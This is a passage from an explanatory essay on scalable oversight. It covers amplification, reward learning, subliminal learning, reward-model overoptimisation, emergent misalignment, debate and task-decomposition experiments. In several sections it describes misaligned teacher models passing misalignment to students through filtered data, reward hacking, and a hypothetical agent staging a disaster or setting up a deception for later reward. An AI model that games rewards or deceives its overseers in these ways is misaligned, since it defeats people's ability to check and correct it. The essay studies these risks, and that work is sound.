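With 10,000 lists and a model of 7 billion parameters, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent in the most effective version of the standard set-up. During training, each list came after a standard message that gave the model's name. When the researchers left that message out of the test, only 12.9 per cent of answers mentioned wolves. The effect also disappeared when training adjusted all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added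 parameters and needs less computation. Nief and colleagues therefore regard subliminal learning as an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

The original explanation, which *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises, is that the student starts out close to the teacher. A simplified calculation shows why this would matter. Let θ be the parameters that both models start from, and θ + Δ the teacher's parameters once it has acquired the trait. For a prompt x, let g(x) describe how the model's output changes as each parameter changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g(x) · Δ. One small training step to close these gaps moves the student in the direction

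Σ g(x) (g(x) · Δ)

where the sum runs over the prompts. To see how far this direction agrees with Δ, multiply the two:

Σ (g(x) · Δ)²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the step never takes the student away from Δ overall, whatever the prompts are about. Training on numbers can therefore pull the student towards the teacher's other traits. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs respond differently to each parameter change, and the step need not point towards Δ. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific account, in which the student learns an internal direction closely aligned with the one that produces the teacher's preference.

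Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different parameters, a condition that *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still states without qualification. More recent experiments show that the condition is not strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student named the target animal with a higher probability than every control, and the typical size of the gain when it did:

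| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

So a shared starting point is unnecessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model, contrary to Nief's conclusion that the effect depends on LoRA. Most of their detailed experiments studied a preference for some animal in a model with only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different models often followed training long enough to damage the student's command of language.

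A love of wolves is harmless, but the same thing can happen with misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, first made teacher models misaligned by training them on harmful answers in a narrow area, such as medical advice. They then used these teachers to train students that had started from the same aligned model, on ordinary prompts or mathematics problems. Another AI model counted how many of the students' answers to later test questions were coherent but misaligned. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the rate was 6.7 per cent before any of this training and 83.3 per cent for the teachers. The students' rates were:

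| What the student learned from | Ordinary prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's probabilities for every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own words | 67.2% | 24.5% |

For the first two methods on ordinary prompts, the researchers removed visibly misaligned answers from the training data. In the third, the student never saw any of the teacher's writing. With another model, the result was the same when the researchers also filtered out the student's own misaligned answers. Students even became misaligned by learning the teacher's probabilities for the words in correct solutions to mathematics problems, with a misalignment rate of 21.8 per cent.

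The third method falls between copying and maximising, since the student tries to raise a score that measures how closely it resembles the teacher. Both kinds of training can therefore pass on a fault that nobody would find by reading the data. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data.

This is partly good news for the second premise. When the researchers replaced the misaligned teacher with an aligned one, the same three methods returned misaligned students almost to their original rates. Good behaviour also passes from teacher to student, perhaps more easily than bad, though Askin and colleagues suspect this is because the models had already had extensive safety training.

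A hidden fault in Aₙ may reach Aₙ₊₁ even if the overseer checks every answer. In the 2018 experiments, the agent learned from answers that relied on recent versions of itself, so teacher and student had almost the same parameters. If the overseer writes the final answers herself, less of the fault may pass on, because the student then learns from her words rather than from those of the Aₙ copies. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

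Developers might also look for the traces that a trait leaves in the student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) trains students on several datasets from one teacher and looks for a parameter change that the students share. The change that carries the trait is small but nearly identical across datasets, while other changes vary more. The method could help developers who don't know which trait to look for, though a shared change isn't necessarily a bad one.

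### Optimising an imperfect score

An agent that maximises a learned reward can go wrong even if it inherits no fault from its teacher, because its own search can find faults in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage this does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for this experiment, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its comparisons, then optimised language models against the proxies.

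They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting behaviour, they took the square root of the KL divergence and called it d. For best-of-n,

d² = log n − (n − 1) / n

so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. The gold reward R, measured from a starting value of zero, closely followed

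R = d (α − β d) for best-of-n

R = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down.

In the best-of-n case, the peak is where the slope α − 2βd equals zero. This gives

d = α / (2β), where R = α² / (4β)

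At twice that distance, all the gain is gone. The values α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, give the following rewards:

| Number of answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 3.89 | 0.86 |

The same calculation gives a peak at log d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

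As in the Atari experiments, the proxy's score keeps rising after the gold reward has started to fall. If the proxy's mistakes were well-behaved, independent random noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on noise, but the gold reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's mistakes on answers unlike those it learned from. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training data, and the proxy may keep giving them higher scores even when the extra words add nothing.

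Two of their results are encouraging for a chain of agents. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so people could safely optimise against them for longer. When the researchers replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold reward peaked at nearly the same distance, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy any more than the weaker one had.

This second result may not generalize, because the researchers tested only two model sizes and neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warn that their formulas may break down for models that can. The formulas also leave out any difference between what human judges choose and what they want, because the experiment treated the gold model's judgments as correct by definition.

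A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. In one set of experiments, this worked no better than stopping the training early. At a given distance from the starting behaviour, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers thought other training settings might change this.

### More comparisons or more rounds

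Developers can also train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods well, with another model's preferences in place of the gold reward.

Gao's work left open exactly how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain from optimisation. Suppose that the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that a KL divergence of K separates the trained model from its starting point, and that people have made M comparisons. The expected gain is then at most

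σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the brackets has a simple explanation. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and they provide no information about any others. Even a perfect learner can do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log N) above average.

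Moving further from the starting point can help up to this limit, after which more optimisation only adds to the risk of exploiting the reward model. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. When M is large, doubling the maximum gain requires multiplying log M by about four, so a project that had used 1,000 comparisons would need roughly a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a large gold model. The relationship accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gain they achieved, and about 95 to 96 per cent when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the judgments. With the smallest proxy, a formula using log M instead of its square root fitted about as well. They have not yet tested the relationship with human preferences, or when training a model instead of selecting and reweighting its answers.

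The limit applies to a single round, with gains measured against the range of answers the starting model already gives. A new round starts from a better model and can collect comparisons of its answers, so several modest steps may achieve what one long step cannot. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy for each, the final gold reward increases by

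β d log k

Ten rounds add about 2.3βd. This estimate assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up. The researchers expected it to fail when the rounds became very short.

This supports the idea behind iterated amplification that an overseer should train each agent to be only slightly more capable than the last. But the calculation assumes she judges the tenth agent's work as accurately as the first's. If her judgments become less reliable as the work gets harder, β may rise each round and cancel the benefit.

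### When one bad habit spreads

Training on a flawed reward may also change how an agent behaves on other tasks. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, Askin and colleagues cite a model that began to endorse extremist politics and rule by AI after being trained only to write insecure code.

In their own experiments, the researchers trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers in one of twelve areas, each combining a subject, such as medicine or finance, with a type of task, such as giving advice or writing a summary. The misbehaviour tended to spread easily from one subject to another but less easily between types of task. A model that had learned to give bad medical advice was therefore likely to give bad financial advice too, and somewhat less likely to write bad summaries.

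Repair was easier. Training on good answers from almost any of the twelve areas reduced the misbehaviour to nearly zero, even when the misbehaviour had come from training on a different type of task. A developer who discovers the problem may therefore be able to correct it without knowing exactly what caused it.

These models learned from harmful examples rather than from an exploitable reward, but some evidence suggests that reward hacking can have similar effects. Askin and colleagues cite research on realistic training, of the kind used for commercial models. Researchers removed the episodes of reward hacking from the data, but models trained on the rest still became misaligned. Filtering out visible misconduct had also failed to prevent misalignment in models trained on the answers of misaligned teachers.

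### Approving one step at a time

Rewarding an agent's actions one at a time, as in approval-based amplification, is another way to limit the danger of maximising. In the 2018 discussion, a reader asked whether such an agent would create situations in which some action looked especially reasonable, like a villain who secretly causes a disaster so that people will see him stop it.

One suggested answer was to reward changes in the overseer's estimate of how good the situation is. If Vₜ is her estimate after t steps, the reward for the next step is Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ. If the villain's disaster lowers her estimate by 10 and ending it raises the estimate by 10, the two rewards cancel and he gains nothing.

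This works only if she notices the disaster when it happens, and another reader pointed out a further problem. Over n steps, the rewards add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

All the intermediate estimates cancel, so an agent that plans for the whole sequence is trying to make the final situation look as good as possible. It could accept a low score on one step to set up a deception that earns a higher score later.

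The reply was that the agent should look only a short way ahead. A long scheme would then have to look good to the overseer at every step. She would judge each action by whether she understands and approves of it, without waiting for results that the agent might have faked.

The drawback is the loss of ingenuity that Leike and colleagues objected to. Any improvement has to come from an overseer who can see further ahead than the agent, and amplification is supposed to provide such an overseer.

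## Whether the overseer stays ahead of the agent it trains

An overseer can foresee more than an agent only if she is more capable than it is. The third premise of the inductive argument is that a person working with copies of Aₙ is smart enough to oversee the training of Aₙ₊₁. If she is not, an agent that copies her stops improving, and an agent that learns from her judgments may learn to produce work that only looks good. The two routes support this premise with different hypotheses about the tasks people want done.

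### Two hypotheses

Capability amplification relies on the factored cognition hypothesis. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, gives a loose version of the hypothesis, that people can solve complex intellectual tasks by repeatedly dividing them into subtasks that are self-contained, interpretable and easier than the original. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing what it is for. The parts of a hard physics problem, for example, would have to make sense to someone who doesn't know the problem is about physics. Ordinary division of labour requires much less, since most teams know what their project is.

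Reward learning relies on the second assumption of Leike and colleagues, that for many tasks people want done, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. "Easier" can mean that evaluation takes less labour or fewer insights, or it can have its formal meaning from complexity theory.

Neither hypothesis implies the other, because a task can be easy to divide without being easy to check, and vice versa. Thousands of clerks can share the work of counting a country's population, but checking the total takes about as much work as counting. It is easy to check that a route visits every point in a network once and returns to its start, but nobody knows how to split the search for such a route into a manageable number of easy parts. Recursive reward modelling needs both hypotheses to hold to some degree. A user who wants a novel doesn't have to divide the writing, but she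 does have to divide the work of judging it among her assistants.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

In late 2018, Goldhaber and Evans tested whether people could solve problems when each person had very little time. They recruited 103 programmers and gave them problems from Project Euler, whose puzzles require both mathematical insight and a working program. One simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who had not seen the problem. The relay ended when a player found the right answer.

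The players started 40 problems and solved four. A single player would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes to solve a problem, and the relays spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. The work was spread unevenly, and only 25 problems had more than five contributors, but many relays probably spent enough time for one person to have solved the problem.

In the longest relay, 41 players worked on a problem whose code contained a mistake in a single line. The mistake was still there at the end because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find it. Players on another problem came within a hundred-millionth of the right answer without solving it. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had asked for something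 specific, such as a fast test for prime numbers, which is the kind of self-contained subtask the hypothesis requires.

Goldhaber and Evans did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and they thought players might improve with practice. The relay also differs from amplification, in which the overseer keeps her question in view, asks for the parts she needs and combines the answers. Each relay player instead had to work out the state of the whole project from someone else's notes. The experiment shows how hard it is to hand over unfinished work, but it gives only weak evidence about problems that someone has already divided well.

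### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tried a tree of subtasks instead of a chain, and asked people to judge arguments instead of producing solutions, so its experiment bears on both hypotheses. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims, each with supporting quotations. A second expert chose quotations that might undermine the case.

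Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller claims were true, and others estimated how likely one smaller claim was given the quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

| What the judges could use | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
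|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges in the bottom row knew almost nothing about a review, yet they rejected 24 of 25 false claims about it. However, Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, setting each row's separately to accept as many true claims as possible while rarely accepting false ones. With a different and quite reasonable pass mark, the divided arguments led judges to accept nine false claims and reject 12 true ones. Ought also could not tell whether the bottom two rows really differ, which matters because amplification depends on further division making the overseer better.

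Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. In eight of the nine trees that misled them, they did not notice that necessary evidence was missing. For example, one false claim that a film is about high-school activists was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer was insulting immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the characters were adults, since one is a college graduate, but no short quotation made this clear. True claims could seem unsupported when a review conveyed its opinion over a whole paragraph instead of stating it outright.

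Larger trees might let people argue about such subtleties, as Ought hoped, but they also require more reliable judges. If judges accept each sound step 90 per cent of the time, a sound four-step argument passes 66 per cent of the time and a sound 40-step argument 1.5 per cent. Adding judges to each step would help only if they didn't all overlook the same thing.

### Whether real work divides

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that experiments like the relay were bound to fail. In a deliberately one-sided polemic, which he warned was less kind than his considered opinion, he argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly people divide intellectual problems. He wrote that most employees are honestly trying to help, but that good coordination and clean boundaries between people's work are scarce.

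Wentworth's example is a business owner who needs a contract. She doesn't know the law, and her lawyer doesn't know exactly what she wants. An owner who was also a contract expert would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. People have had this problem for centuries and could make a great deal of money by solving it, yet he knows of no general solution.

An engineer with similar doubts described design teams he had worked on. Ten people could design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge largely overlapped. Sometimes the best answer to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, or to notice that the customer's requirements differed from what everyone had assumed. He expected a project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

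Rohin Shah, who is more hopeful, gave several reasons why companies are a poor guide. Like Christiano, he expected copies of one agent to have fewer conflicts than employees. Developers can also work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each person. Finally, the hierarchy grows exponentially, so 100 rounds with two helpers each approximate 2¹⁰⁰ agents. A group that large may have strategies that no human organisation could use. Wentworth accepted the point about training but replied that, if so much depends on it, testing it on people should be a high priority. The argument from size did not persuade him, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

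Critics of amplification also disagree about whether copies of one agent would avoid the inefficiencies of human organisations. Wei Dai pointed out that economic theory traces many of these to people's differing interests, which copies would not have. In reply, someone described a shared house whose members trusted each other completely but still spent hours each week of the pandemic negotiating what they could safely do. Charging everyone a price for each unit of risk removed most of the negotiation, because the hard part had been finding out how much one person valued an activity and how much it burdened the others. Copies of one agent would have the same difficulty whenever they held different information.

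The relay does little to settle this dispute, because Shah had also predicted that it would go badly. Before any games took place, he estimated that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he did to solve one of the problems, or about 1,500 players. He would have been much more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes. Sceptics accept that markets and production lines divide some kinds of work very well. They object that aligning powerful agents this way requires that nearly every important problem can be divided, including all the problems that come up along the way, and that a single exception could block it.

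Christiano and colleagues require only a small gain from delegation. That is enough for one round, but the gains have to continue. If delegation makes each agent 10 per cent better than the last, by some suitable measure, 50 rounds make it 117 times as good. If the gain instead halves every round, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent.

### Language models that call themselves

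*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to think that division is always possible. It studies a language model that can call itself. When the model reaches a subtask, it opens a new context, a separate text to read and write in, and solves the subtask there. The program returns only the answer to the original context and discards the rest of the work. Inside the new context, the model can call itself again.

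They prove that every problem a computer can solve divides like this. If the computation takes T steps, each context needs to hold at most the original input plus an amount of text proportional to log T. For example, numbering the steps of a million-step computation takes only about 20 binary digits. A model that reasons in a single text may need exponentially more room. Methods that repeatedly summarise the text so far do better, but are still provably weaker than deep recursion.

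A Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, illustrates the idea. The symbol in square 7 after 1,000 steps depends only on what was in squares 6, 7 and 8, and on where the machine was, after 999 steps. To find that symbol, a context can ask about each of those three squares and then apply the machine's rule. Each of these questions leads to three more about step 998, and so on back to the start.

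This can take an extremely long time. The basic model does not store earlier answers, so the same questions are repeated. After 20 levels there are about 3.5 billion questions, only 41 of them different. Storing the answers would avoid much of the repetition. Yang and colleagues also note that the chain of calls may have to be exponentially deep, and that recursion doesn't help a model find a fact hidden in an input too long for it to read.

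The theorem shows that a small context need not limit capability, but it does not settle the sceptics' broader worry. An overseer needs divisions that she can find for herself and whose parts she understands. The theorem's division starts from a program that already solves the problem. Its subtasks are self-contained and easy, but a person asked about square 7 learns nothing about what the computation is doing or why. This is very close to Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, in which the workers' good intentions have no effect on the result.

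The experiments in the same paper also don't test whether a model can find a good way to divide a problem. One model learned to solve logic puzzles from examples of recursive search, and another learned to evaluate Go positions on a 4 × 4 board from the records of an exact solver. Both became more accurate on long problems while using small contexts, but they learned how to divide the work from their training data.

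In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), *Recursive Language Models*, the model has to choose its own divisions. The program stores the user's input outside the model, which at first learns little more than how long the input is. The model then writes code to look at parts of the input, split it up and pass the pieces to other models. In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 did the coordinating and the smaller GPT-5-mini did the delegated work. The table gives scores out of 100 on four kinds of task:

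| Method | Questions about computer code | Research in 1,000 documents | Totals over a long list | Comparing pairs in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, but no delegation | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of delegation | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research task because the documents were far too long for it to read. The gains over the first row are therefore large, but on the first two tasks they came mostly from letting the model handle the input with code. The effect of delegation is the difference between the second row and those below it. It was large for the two list tasks, where the model has to interpret almost every entry, and small for research. On questions about code, three levels of delegation did no better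 than none. With a different model, Qwen3-Coder, one level of delegation lowered the score on that task from 66 to 56.

Deeper delegation showed the clearest benefit on comparing pairs, though that test had only 20 questions. The task also divides in an obvious way, since a short program can apply the same question to each pair. The code questions are closer to the engineer's problem with the laser, because a model has to work out which files are relevant to each other.

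Zhang and colleagues also trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of a much larger model managing helpers. Its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent, although the examples came from unrelated subjects. This fits the 2018 toy experiments, which found that learning to divide a task can take much less training than learning to do it. But the teacher here was stronger than the model it trained, while the third premise is about an overseer who has to train an agent more capable than the ones that help her.

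### Finding an answer and checking it

Leike and colleagues support the second hypothesis with an analogy from complexity theory, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei had introduced earlier in 2018. An agent proposes a behaviour x, and the user decides whether it is good, which the analogy treats as a test φ with a yes-or-no result. Training an agent to find a good behaviour is then like solving

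∃x φ(x)

which means "there is an x that passes the test φ". The round trip through a network is a problem of this form. Twenty towns allow about 60 quadrillion possible round trips, but checking that one of them uses only existing roads takes just 20 steps. Complexity theorists call the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions NP, and the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly P. Most of them believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, there are problems for which evaluating is much easier than producing.

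Help from another agent corresponds to a longer formula:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

Some tasks can be written as "there is an x such that, for every y, the pair passes the test". Suppose x is a research paper and y a criticism of it. The paper is good if it survives every possible criticism, but the user can't think of them all. So agent A₂ writes the paper, agent A₁ looks for the most damaging criticism, and the user only has to decide whether the paper survives that one. A third agent might supply the best defence against each criticism, which adds another "there is" to the statement. Each level of recursive reward modelling adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". Since almost any formal statement that mathematicians care about needs only finitely many alternations, Leike and his co-authors suggest that the method could cover a very general range of tasks.

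The analogy assumes that φ is always right. Human judges make mistakes, as Ought's did, and a search for an x that passes the test will find a bad x that the judge accepts just as readily as a good one. The analogy also assumes that A₁ finds the worst criticism. In recursive reward modelling, A₁ is the earlier and usually weaker agent, so "for every criticism" covers only the criticisms A₁ can think of. The third premise is that these are enough. Complexity theory can't be used to check this, because its formulas put no limit on the ability of whoever supplies y.

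For yes-or-no questions, where a bare answer is no easier to check than to find, Leike and his co-authors rely on the agent's explanation. If the question is whether a network has a round trip and the answer is yes, the agent can show the user the trip. If the answer is no, nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof, and the explanation may be as long as the search. Many questions about safety have this form. An agent can point to a plan's harmful side effect if it finds one, but the claim that there is none covers everything the plan might do.

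Even if P and NP differ, the difference concerns only how the difficulty of certain precisely defined problems grows in the worst case. For tasks such as making economic policy, the second hypothesis rests on everyday examples, such as peer reviewers who assess research they could not have done themselves. But those reviewers are usually experts in the same field, with abilities close to the author's.

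### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

One way to give the judge a stronger critic is to use a copy of the agent under review. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that convinces her. Like recursive reward modelling, debate has a structure of alternating quantifiers, in which each side looks for the best reply to the other. But in debate the critic can be exactly as capable as the agent it criticizes. Leike and colleagues mention that their own scheme could also use copies of one agent as the players in an adversarial game.

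Debate also saves the judge from considering every possible argument. If each side has ten possible statements at every turn, six turns allow a million debates, but the judge has to follow only one. When both sides play well, a debater who makes a false statement expects the other to attack it, so the debate moves to the weakest point of the case. In iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues explain, an independent copy of the agent answers each subquestion, whereas in debate a debater with a side to defend answers it. The debater has more reason to mislead than the copy does, but its opponent has a strong reason to expose it.

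This protection depends on the opponent being able to find the flaw. Suppose a debater presents a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion, and neither side knows which one of the steps is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The opponent may have excellent evidence that the conclusion is false, but has only one chance in 1,000 of guessing the bad step. Dividing the argument into parts doesn't help, because each part looks as plausible as the others. The judge could refuse to believe any long argument that the opponent cannot check, but she would then also reject sound arguments of the same length.

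Ought's judges encountered a milder form of the obfuscated argument problem. An expert claimed that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. Four supporting claims about the film's politics or its spread together seemed to establish this. In fact, the reviewer was glad that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation showed the fault. Ought proposed letting critics explain themselves in their own words, which should work whenever the critic has located the fault. An obfuscated argument is a worse problem because the critic cannot locate a specific fault to report.

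### Measuring oversight where experts can check

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, proposed a way to test oversight on real problems while experts can still judge the answers. It is called sandwiching because the model's knowledge of a subject falls between that of the people who use it and that of experts. For example, people who can't program might try to get good code from a model that can, using any method of supervision they like. Experts only assess the result at the end. If the non-experts do as well as an expert would have, their supervision method has made up for what they didn't know.

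Such a test has an outside standard, which the intended applications lack, and it uses people, unlike the 2018 experiments. Wentworth likes the idea but expects disappointing results, for the same reason that the business owner and her lawyer write a worse contract than one person with both kinds of knowledge would. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because the method can be tested only on subjects that have experts, and the critical rounds of amplification come after the agent has surpassed every expert.

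One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay suggested that work passes through three stages as AI improves. At first people do it better than machines. Then a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Finally, the person's contributions only make the machine's work worse. Chess and Go seem to have followed this sequence. If other work does too, the human overseer will at some point stop adding to the capability of the group of AI copies she leads. The group could still outperform a single copy because it has more copies and more time. But her advantage over the next agent would then come entirely from the copies, and she would depend on them to tell her which of her own decisions were making the result worse.
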